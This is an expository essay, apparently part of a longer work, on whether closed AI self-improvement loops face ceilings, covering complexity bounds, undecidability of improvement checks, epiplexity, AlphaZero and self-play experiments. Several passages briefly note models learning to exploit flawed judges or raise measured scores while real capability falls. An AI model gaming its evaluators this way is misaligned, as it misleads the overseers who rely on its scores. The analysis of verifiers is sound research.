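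This bound has come up before in debates about self-improvement. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents receive no outside information on how to improve. Mahoney later proposed a formal definition, which Yampolskiy (2015) summarises in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Under this definition, a program has a goal if its output keeps scoring higher, without a maximum, the longer it runs. The program is self-improving if it can print a successor that does better at the same goal, and each successor can do the same, forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

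In *A model of RSI*, a thread on the same mailing list, Denis (2008) objected that a program gains little by rewriting itself, because a program and its data are not substantially different. Mahoney conceded that the proposed definitions did not distinguish a self-rewriting program from an ordinary one that would do better with more time. The log *t* bound also applies to any deterministic program that runs for a long time, including ones that achieve a great deal.

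In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts the bound but denies that it limits intelligence. He gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. The winner may be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity but can do nothing.

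Short programs can also be very capable if they have enough time. A program that tries every possible continuation of a chess game fits on a page and would eventually find the best move in any position. Complexity can even fall as capability rises, as when a system replaces a long table of memorised sums, some of them wrong, with a short rule for addition.

A system's description length does limit some guarantees about what it can do. Yudkowsky explains that a program that correctly decides whether every program up to a certain size will ever stop must itself be about that complex. A LessWrong discussion, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, cites a similar result for prediction: a system needs high complexity to eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A deterministic closed loop could therefore extend either guarantee by only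 about log *t* bits. But these guarantees cover every possible program or sequence up to a given complexity, including vast numbers that nobody will encounter. The same discussion rejects the assumption that a better model of the world must be more complex.

Truly random draws would let a loop exceed the log *t* bound, because each draw can add a bit to the loop's description, but these bits carry no information about the world. Zenil and colleagues cite results by Leonid Levin that limit algorithmic information much as the data-processing inequality limits Shannon information. They conclude that conservation of information sets a ceiling but does not determine what a system with limited computing power can reach below it.

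### What self-revision can compute

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Lu examines whether a system could get past limits of this kind by revising itself, including the part that makes the revisions.

Let *A* be the resources that the system can consult, such as a database or a tool. If each revision is a computable step that uses only *A*, one fixed program with access to *A* can run the whole process and give the system's answer when it stops. Any yes-or-no problem that the system always answers correctly was therefore already computable from *A*. This holds even if the system replaces its evaluator, its improvement procedure and the interpreter that runs its code, however many revisions it makes before answering.

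Yampolskiy gives a shorter argument that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into one that can. Rewriting itself and then running the new program is a way of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works only if we credit the original program with everything its successors will ever do. By that standard, a program that must revise itself for a thousand years before it can prove a theorem can already prove it.

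Lu gives a simple example of improvement that continues forever without going beyond what was computable at the start. A system has a slow method for solving some problem. It works through the possible inputs in order and stores each answer in a table, so it can answer more and more questions quickly.

Finite outside data would not raise this limit. A programmer could write any finite data set into the program from the start, so the data cannot make an uncomputable problem, such as the halting problem, computable. Computability theory therefore gives no reason to expect a closed loop to stop improving before an open one, unless the open loop has continuing access to something that answers uncomputable questions.

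The limit also applies only to answers the system commits to. Suppose a system answers "never stops" for every program, then runs the program and changes its answer if the program stops. Each answer changes at most once and is eventually right, so endless revision can converge on a solution to the halting problem. But no general procedure can determine when an answer of "never stops" has become final, so the system cannot use this method to guarantee that such an answer is correct.

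### Can a program recognise an improvement?

A self-improving system also has to decide which changes to keep. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program can always make this decision correctly. Their proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a very different kind of fixed-point theorem from Banach's.

Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does, even if the two programs have different code. The theorem doesn't use a distance between programs, and applying *f* repeatedly need not lead to *e*. In practice, the theorem lets a programmer write a program that refers to its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use it to construct programs that simulate themselves in order to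 improve themselves, though they conclude that improvement is undecidable in general.

In the proof by Moser and colleagues, a gate is a program that examines the current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and always returns a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that prints 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program *q* that runs the gate on *p* and *q* itself, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

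| Gate's verdict on *q* | What *q* prints | Score of *q* | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Accepts a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | Rejects a real improvement |

Every gate fails on some program like this, so no gate is both sound and complete. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

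Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general test for any nontrivial property of what programs do. They then show that a search program with the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals must also sometimes fail, because the list can include a program whose behaviour depends on which proposal the search selects.

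Randomness does not help either. If a gate used coin tosses and had at most a one-third chance of error on every pair of programs, an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses, return the more probable verdict, and always be right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to find, but the program still exists.

These results apply to every fully automatic gate, including one in a loop that receives new data. They do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that the theorem describes.

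### Successors that a designer fully understands

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a different argument that a chain of ever-better designers must end. The agents in this argument have unlimited time and know all the logical consequences of what they know, and a program could list everything they know.

The argument ranks agents by ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The ordinal *ω* comes after all the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and *ω* + 1 comes next. Programs can describe many of these ordinals. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal above all those whose descriptions it knows to be valid.

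Suppose one agent designs another, knows the new agent's code and knows that everything the new agent believes is true. The designer can then describe the smallest ordinal above all those the new agent recognises. The designer also knows that this description is valid, so it recognises that ordinal too and must rank higher than the new agent. A chain of agents in which each knows these things about the next can't be infinite, because the ranks would decrease at every step and ordinals can't decrease forever.

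Alexander presents this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, not a disproof, and describes a way around it. Two designers could each write part of the successor's code and keep it secret from the other, so that neither knew the whole.

There are also more ordinary ways around the limit. A developer who trains a neural network can inspect every weight without knowing that all the network's beliefs are true. The ranking counts everything an agent would recognise given unlimited time, so it ignores speed. A successor could rank lower than its designer and still solve in a minute a problem that would take the designer a century. As with the gate theorem, outside information does not remove the limit, because the argument allows the designer to learn every observation its successor has made.

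### Partial and statistical checks

A gate can be useful without being both sound and complete. For example, it can accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, but it could still accept infinitely many others.

Another option is a time limit. If a program must print 1 within *T* steps to score, and there are only finitely many proposals, a search program can run each proposal for *T* steps and pick one that scores higher. The self-referential program is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search before printing anything. That takes more than *T* steps, so it scores 0.

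A time limit can also hide losses. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the limit on every one, so its measured score is 0. Each update brings one of these slow tasks under the limit but makes the program fail another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues use this construction to show that a loop can get worse even when its gate applies its own standard perfectly, and they recommend occasional tests with a longer limit.

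Statistical checks avoid the theorem in a different way. The result about randomised gates requires a low error rate on every possible pair of programs, but a real loop needs reliable results only for the changes it is likely to consider. Suppose one version of a system solves 60 per cent of a certain kind of task and the next solves 65 per cent. If each version attempts 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the test would very probably detect the improvement.

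An experiment by Lu shows that a statistical guarantee can be much easier to obtain than certainty. A learner asked a teacher about a hidden yes-or-no rule and had to decide when it could safely stop asking. In a setting where inputs that revealed the whole rule were rare, the learner could stop in only 5 per cent of trials when the test required certainty about every input. It could stop in 91 per cent when the test required only strong evidence that its error rate was at most 2 per cent, and its average error was then 0.3 per cent. The statistical test needed many extra labelled examples.

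An inconsistent judge can still be good enough to train a model. Li and colleagues had a language model check 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each. It gave identical verdicts on every requirement all 16 times for only 24 per cent of the responses. Yet when they used this judge to reward another model, the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of task. They think this worked because random errors, unlike a consistent bias, cancel out over many examples.

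Statistical checks become unreliable if the system learns to pass the specific tests it is given, so a long-running loop needs new tests. In arithmetic or formal proof, a closed loop can generate as many as it needs and check the answers by rule. It can't do this for unknown facts about the world, because the data-processing inequality applies both to its answers and to the answer key it would check them against.

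## Can computation and fixed rules replace outside information?

Computation can mostly replace outside information when everything worth knowing follows from fixed rules. For example, a program that started with little more than the rules of chess learned to beat the strongest chess program of its day. But computation cannot supply facts that don't follow from what the system starts with. And in fields other than games, mathematics and programming, it is hard to build an evaluator that stays reliable as the system improves.

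### Having data and using them

The data-processing inequality limits what a learner could get from its data with unlimited computing power. Real learners start far below that limit. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of *n* positions, exactly one of which, chosen at random, carries a mark. A learner has the whole list on its disk but has inspected only *b* positions. On average, the inspection has revealed

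log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) × log₂(*n* − *b*)

bits about where the mark is. With 1,024 positions, the location is worth 10 bits. If the learner inspects 512 of them, it has an even chance of finding the mark and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise it learns only that the mark is in the other half, which is worth 1 bit. The average is 5.5 bits, although the list contained all 10 from the start.

The same applies to computations harder than reading a list. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, but finding that they are 89 and 97 takes a search.

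Zenil and colleagues also tested this idea in an experiment. They gave several prediction methods the first 16 bits of a sequence generated by a hidden program and had them predict the next 64. One method took a fixed set of 11,250 programs, kept those that matched the 16 bits and averaged their predictions. Its accuracy rose as the researchers allowed longer programs, reaching 74.8 per cent, even though they gave it no more of the sequence. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits reached 54.4 per cent, little better than guessing.

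The comparison with the network is not quite fair, because the search started with information the network lacked, namely a set that contained the hidden program. But that set never changed, so the search's accuracy rose through computation.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The measure separates this structure from the remainder, which looks random to the learner.

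Let *T* be a limit on running time. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data *X* and run within this limit, let *P*\* be the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The epiplexity of the data is the length of *P*\*, and the time-bounded entropy is the average number of further bits needed with *P*\*.

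Suppose a 100-bit program leaves 900,000 bits of a data set to record, while a 50,000-bit program leaves 700,000. The totals are 900,100 and 750,000 bits. If no other program within the time limit gives a smaller total, the data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 700,000. A record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other. The sequence 010101… has little entropy and little epiplexity.

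Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the training curve. For each piece of training data, they take the model's loss when that piece is first used in training and subtract the final model's loss on it. The sum of these differences is their estimate, roughly the area between the training curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the estimate is about 500,000 bits. Noise gives an estimate near zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data give a low one because the loss falls almost at once.

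This estimate is not a rigorous bound. A slower, more rigorous method trains a student network on a teacher's samples. It usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank data sets in a similar order.

### Can computation create something to learn?

Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic computation can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has *k* bits and the string has *n*, the entropy for an observer with limited computing time rises by nearly *n* − *k* bits. An observer with unlimited computing power would see no increase, because it could try every seed.

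This theorem does not help a learner, because the new content is random to it and the string has almost no epiplexity. Another of their theorems shows that epiplexity has no upper limit, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the guaranteed amount grows only logarithmically with the size of the data, and the proof does not construct an example. The case that computation creates learnable structure therefore depends on experiments.

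The clearest experiment uses cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once based on their own values and those of their two neighbours. The update rule is a table with eight entries, so 8 bits describe it completely. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 updates.

| Update rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
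|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| Rule 30 | Does not fall | High | Low |
| Rule 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs are equally short and run for the same amount of time, but only rule 54 gives a learner much to discover. Its patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model can learn them as shortcuts.

A learner with enough computing power does not need the shortcuts. In a related test with 64 updates, once the computing budget passed a certain level, the best description came from a model that worked through the intermediate rows, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The result does not conflict with the data-processing inequality because computation creates structure only for learners that lack the computing power to simulate every step.

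The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same human chess games, with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first produced more epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the board-first models were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that more structure does not guarantee more skill at a particular task.

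### Epiplexity in self-play

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured epiplexity in a working self-improvement loop. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote small programming puzzles and solved them, and a computer ran the programs to check the answers. In each puzzle, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or infer the program from example inputs and outputs.

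Over nine rounds, the solver's reward rose for all three kinds, but epiplexity showed no steady trend. These are the results for inferring programs:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Epiplexity (thousands of bits) | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |

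Liu and colleagues conclude that a rising reward can hide an unstable or deteriorating supply of training data. They argue that lasting improvement needs learnable information to increase from round to round.

The epiplexity figures are hard to interpret because they jump between two levels, near 77 and near 460. The measurement method may explain part of this. The researchers trained a network on each data set for several passes and took the estimate from the pass that gave the shortest total description. If the best pass changed between rounds, the estimate could jump even if the data had hardly changed. Liu and colleagues warn that the measure has not yet been widely validated.

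In another experiment, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used epiplexity as the reward. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes how they trained one model to generate texts and another to learn from them. The generator received a higher reward when a new batch lowered the learner's loss on all the texts so far. Nothing outside the two models checked the texts. Both models started as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

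The researchers then fine-tuned the learner on seven language tasks. It scored 76.7 on average, compared with 73.9 for a model that had not trained on the generated texts. But a learner trained with a generator that never changed scored 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on the reward. When both models started with random weights, the generated texts made essentially no difference. The loop seems to have made better use of what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

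### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, also began with random weights, but it was given the rules of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that, with no other knowledge of the games, the program surpassed human play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours.

Its training repeats three steps:

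1. **Search.** A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The program then explores many possible continuations. As Silver (2018) describes, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable and that have led to good positions.
2. **Self-play.** The program plays both sides of a game and uses the search to choose every move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result.
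3. **Retraining.** The network trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games. The next games use the retrained network.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 per cent and move B 20 per cent. The search finds that A loses the queen three moves later, so it mostly examines B. After retraining, the network gives B the higher probability before any search, and the next search can look further ahead. Each search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the next search starts from a network retrained on those moves.

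Scientific American reported that AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It also won 91 per cent of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo, and 61 per cent against an earlier DeepMind program for Go. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s AlphaZero AI is the new champion in chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) reported that training took nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Thousands of specialised chips generated the training games.

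The rules of chess fit in a short program, but AlphaZero's trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the classical measures of information miss something important. By those measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because an observer with unlimited computing power could work out everything in the network from the rules. Real players have limited computing power, so for them AlphaZero learned a great deal.

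What the network learned applies only to the game it practised. The reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same method works for all three games but that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's loop also has a ceiling. Chess has finitely many positions and a best possible strategy, just as the machine-replacement problem solved by value iteration has a best policy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* notes that experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a perfect player would never lose, and AlphaZero, which lost six games, was still below the ceiling. People already had almost no chance against Stockfish at the time, so the ceiling is far above human play. We therefore can't infer much about how capable a loop can become from a proof that it has a ceiling.

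### Is a fixed rule outside information?

Zenil and colleagues do not count a loop as closed if its output is scored by a fixed rule, and they are right that the rule is necessary. The generator and learner of Su and colleagues started from random weights without such a rule and made no progress. AlphaZero also started from random weights, but its games were scored by fixed rules, and it surpassed every human player.

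A rule for scoring games adds no new observations if it is part of the starting system, however many games it scores. If those scores counted as outside information, the result of any calculation would too.

The rule may be very short, but the loop cannot generate or correct it. If a programmer made a mistake in the code for castling, AlphaZero would master a slightly different game, and self-play would never reveal the mistake. A rule can therefore replace a continuing supply of outside information only for questions it settles, and only if it is right.

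### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul argues that a closed system can master any capability if it meets three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The system's internal signal must be informative and must agree with what the outside observer wants, for as long as the loop runs.
- **Coverage.** The system must keep generating data across the whole range of tasks that the observer cares about.
- **Scale.** The system must have enough computing power and memory.

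AlphaZero meets these conditions well. The rules give correct feedback on every game, the search keeps trying neglected moves, and DeepMind provided the chips.

Correct feedback alone is not enough, because a reward for right answers has no effect on problems the model never solves. In the 15-round experiment by Wang and colleagues, the run that used true answers still declined as its correct solutions became less varied. Since the feedback was sound, the decline looks like a failure of coverage.

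Schaul's claim is compatible with the information argument because of its feedback condition. To learn the result of an unseen coin toss, a closed system would need an internal signal that matched the real result. That signal would be information about the toss, so the system would have to contain it from the start. The claim therefore covers only capabilities for which correct feedback can be built in beforehand.

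Schaul (2024) gives the example of a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The system contains a language model, the proof checker Lean, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. The model earns a point whenever Lean accepts a new proof of a statement on the first list. It can also add its own lemmas to the second list.

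Over time, the model might learn to break difficult theorems into lemmas that it can reuse. Proofs that were once too long to find would then take only a few steps. Schaul imagines the body of proved results growing until it includes the Riemann hypothesis.

In principle, a program could find any proof that exists without learning anything, by checking every possible text in order of length. For a hard theorem, this would take far too long. Learning can make the search short enough to finish.

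### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

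The proof required no new observations, because the hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics. It settled a question that had been open for 167 years, but it would carry no information for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

Claude had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, and it also had human help with the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The case therefore does not show that a closed system like Schaul's would have found a proof.

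It does show how far computation and a reliable checker can go beyond what people have already worked out. The human contribution also differed from a report about an unseen coin toss, because a system that had the axioms could, in principle, prove every theorem in the mathematical literature without help. In pure mathematics, outside information about what is provable saves computation but supplies nothing that computation could never reach. A closed system would have to do the extra computation itself, and the amount may be enormous.

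### What a system has to observe

A simulation by Zenil and colleagues shows that computation cannot make up for missing facts in this way. They again used sequences from 48 hidden programs. Each loop started with 8 true bits of a sequence and added one bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the current leading candidate program predicted each added bit. The other two loops added true bits of the sequence, one from random positions and the other from the positions where the leading candidate programs disagreed most.

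| Source of each new bit | Final accuracy on the next 64 bits | Hidden program recovered | Average rounds to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| True bit, random position | 0.990 | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| True bit, most disputed position | 1.000 | 100% | 5.0 |

When a loop never recovered a program, the averages count it as 15 rounds. The closed loop's accuracy hardly changed from its starting level. Yet its preferred program always agreed with all the evidence the loop had accepted, as in the two successful loops, so checking for internal consistency would not have revealed the problem.

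The true bits in the simulation are new observations of a hidden sequence, and a proof checker or the rules of chess would not have supplied them. The figure of 0.990 therefore shows the value of outside information, although Zenil and colleagues call the source of the bits a verifier and use the result to support independent checking in general. AlphaZero is better evidence for what fixed rules can do. The simulation also shows that computation can make outside information more useful, since choosing the most disputed positions shortened the search by about two rounds.

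The closed loop failed because many programs fit the same 8 bits and disagree about what comes next. The same is true of numbers. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2*n*, which gives 10 next, but it also fits

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4),

which gives 34. A preference for short formulas favours 10, but no calculation from these four numbers can establish which formula produced them.

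Zenil and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a search for the right explanation can fail. Only one of them calls for new observations:

| Why the search fails | What could fix it |
|---|---|
| The system's language has no compact way to express the explanation | A better language |
| The explanation is too long or too slow to test within the budget | More computation |
| The search misses the explanation or tests it badly | A better search |
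| Several explanations fit all the data | New observations |

Many practical questions involve both computation and observation. A system that knows the laws of motion and the present positions of the planets can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but it cannot locate a comet that has left no trace in its data. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could model natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but they consider the computation too large for any physical observer. Even with enough computing power, a system would need to know which of the many worlds allowed by those laws it was in. To work out who won yesterday's election, for example, it would need to know enough about the earlier state of the world as well as the laws of physics.

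### Who checks the checker?

Self-improvement works best where a fixed rule almost never accepts a wrong answer. A good judge can still fail on the problems where progress would matter most. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a judge accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. The judge would accept the one right answer and about ten wrong ones, so about 91 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. A sound proof checker would accept only the right answer.

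On an easier problem that the model solves half the time, the same judge would accept about 500 right answers and five wrong ones. The judge can therefore do very well in tests on familiar problems and still give the model misleading feedback on problems it can barely solve. Training makes this worse if the accepted wrong answers share a feature, because the model learns to produce that feature more often.

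Schaul reviews the usual sources of feedback for language models and finds none of them adequate for a closed system that works in ordinary language. Predicting the next word of human text gives a reliable signal, but it does not measure what people want from an answer and cannot guide a model beyond its training data. People's judgements are the right standard by definition, but if the system asks for them, it is no longer closed. A model trained on past judgements can provide feedback within a closed system, but it becomes less reliable as answers differ more from its training examples, and another model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

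Schaul proposes using many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for everything at once. A separate critic would then choose which games are worth playing, based partly on what the system learned from them. This critic needs less precision than a judge of individual answers, but it still has to be right about what counts as progress, and the closed system has no independent way to check the critic.

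Zenil and colleagues see this as the hardest part of broad self-improvement. A chess program can keep the same definition of winning, but a system that expands into new fields may have to develop new standards. The more of its standards it creates itself, the harder it becomes to tell whether it is improving or just agreeing more with its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues likewise limit part of their design to fields where answers are easy to check.

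In formal mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. They need to do this only once for each statement, however long the proof. Proposals in medicine or politics have no such short statement to check. Finding out whether a judge was right about one usually means trying it or asking the people it affects, and both bring outside information into the loop.

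## What would a loop need to have no ceiling?

A loop has no ceiling if its capability score eventually passes every number. This requires a score with no maximum and gains that add up to more than any finite total. A loop can meet both conditions even when every round is a contraction, if its update map keeps changing, for example because the system moves to larger networks or faster computers.

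### Scores with and without a maximum

A score that never falls and cannot pass 100 per cent must converge, whatever the system does. Speed, the number of problems solved and the length of the tasks a system can complete have no such maximum. The same system can therefore level off on one measure while improving forever on another.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of a system that becomes more reliable, making a mistake once in 100 steps, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. Its accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 per cent and converges to 100, while the average number of steps between mistakes rises tenfold each time and has no limit. Ord makes a similar point about a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Even an infinite value would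 mean only that the model never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

Switching to a logarithmic scale changes the shape of a curve but doesn't create a ceiling. A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of strength, so a program that gains 400 points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten every year. The rating rises in a straight line and the odds rise exponentially, but neither levels off.

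A score with no upper limit can also rise without any gain in capability. A pocket calculator with enough memory could solve new addition problems forever. The absence of a ceiling is interesting only if the score measures the difficulty of the problems solved as well as their number.

### A theorem with two cases

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove a simple theorem about an agent that keeps revising a program. They assume that round *t* raises the program's expected quality by at least some positive amount *η*ₜ, and they distinguish two cases:

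- If quality cannot exceed some number *B*, the gains add up to at most *B* minus the starting quality, so they must shrink towards zero.
- If every gain is at least some fixed positive amount, quality eventually passes every number.

For example, if quality starts at 0.2 and cannot exceed 1, at most eight rounds can gain 0.1 or more.

They interpret the two cases in terms of the changes an agent can reach. They argue that improvement levels off if the set of reachable changes stays fixed, and can continue only if the set grows. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its first case assumes a limit on quality, and a fixed set of changes doesn't necessarily impose one. For instance, the set of all possible proofs never changes but is infinite.

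The two cases also leave out gains such as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which shrink toward zero but still add up to infinity. A loop with these gains would have no ceiling, although Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that escaping the ceiling requires gains that stay above a fixed floor.

They then apply the theorem to an agent with frozen weights and a scaffold that it can rewrite. This requires two further assumptions that they acknowledge they have not proved. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can expand the set of reachable changes. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, then use the script in later rounds to check patches it could not check before. The second is that any given set of weights limits the quality the agent can reach with any scaffold.

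Assuming a maximum is reasonable for a score such as the share of tests passed, but not for every score. A frozen model could write a program that searches all possible proofs in order of length, and the number of theorems the program proved would grow forever, though very slowly.

Their experiment cannot settle whether a fixed scaffold causes a plateau. Two Claude models had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. The average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker model and from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger one. But the score had a maximum of 1, and problems the models had already solved counted as gains of zero, so the average would probably have fallen anyway. The researchers propose a better test, which they have not run, in which they would keep the model fixed, give it increasingly powerful tools, and check whether each new tool raised the plateau.

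### When the update map changes

Banach's theorem requires the same map in every round. The map that takes *x* to *x*/2 + *c* is a contraction with factor ½, and its fixed point is 2*c*. If *c* rises by 1 every round, the fixed point moves up by 2 every round:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Current fixed point | – | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
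| Run from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 6.13 | 8.06 |
| Run from 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 8.38 |

The distance between the two runs still halves every round, from 10 at the start to 0.31 after five rounds. But both runs now follow about 2 behind a moving target and grow without limit. Contraction brings the runs closer together, but it doesn't keep either of them below a ceiling.

Whether *x* has a ceiling depends on whether *c* does. If *c* rises through 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on towards 2, then *x* converges to 4. If *c* eventually passes every number, so does *x*, however slowly *c* rises.

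In a closed loop, the system has to raise *c* by itself, so *c* is part of the state. The full update takes the pair (*x*, *c*) to (*x*/2 + *c*, *c* + 1). This map is the same in every round, but it is not a contraction, because the difference between two values of *c* never shrinks. It also has no fixed point, since *c* + 1 never equals *c*. If developers raise *c* from outside, each round can still be a contraction, but the map changes between rounds. The fixed-point argument requires the same contraction in every round, so it doesn't apply in either case.

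### New resources and new information

Larger networks, more computing power and better learning algorithms could all raise *c* without new information about the task. For example, a chess program on a faster computer can look further ahead under the same rules.

The returns on extra computing power can be small and still add up without limit. If a program searches for proofs written in an alphabet of 50 symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates by 50. Doubling the computing power every round would extend the search by only about one symbol every five or six rounds. The program would still reach proofs of any length, provided the doubling never stopped.

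Better algorithms can do more with the same computer, but any fixed calculation requires some minimum number of steps. Once a program reaches that minimum, further progress has to come from other problems or better hardware.

Larger networks can also make learning less reliable if the amount of data stays the same. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. They prove that a self-modifying learner retains a learning guarantee that holds for every possible source of data if and only if the VC dimensions of all the model families it can reach share a finite limit.

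Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is that error on the training data and error on new data differ by less than about √(*K*/*m*), where *K* is the VC dimension and *m* is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.1 when *K* is 100, but 1 when *K* is 10,000, which guarantees nothing. A learner that can match any labels may have only memorised the ones it saw.

In one simulation, a learner that kept increasing its capacity got worse on new data. A second learner accepted a change only if it improved results on separate test data by a clear margin and stayed within a limit on capacity. The second learner made a few early changes, then levelled off with a lower error.

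This limit applies to what can be guaranteed, and many large neural networks predict well without a guarantee. The limit on capacity can also rise with the number of examples, so a closed loop that generates and checks its own examples, as in formal mathematics, could grow its networks along with its data.

### How growth could continue

Ord begins with models in which the rate of improvement depends only on current capability, *A*:

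d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*).

If *f* is continuous, a ceiling in this model is a level at which *f* falls to zero, so capability stops changing. Capability therefore has no ceiling if *f* is positive at the starting level and every level above it.

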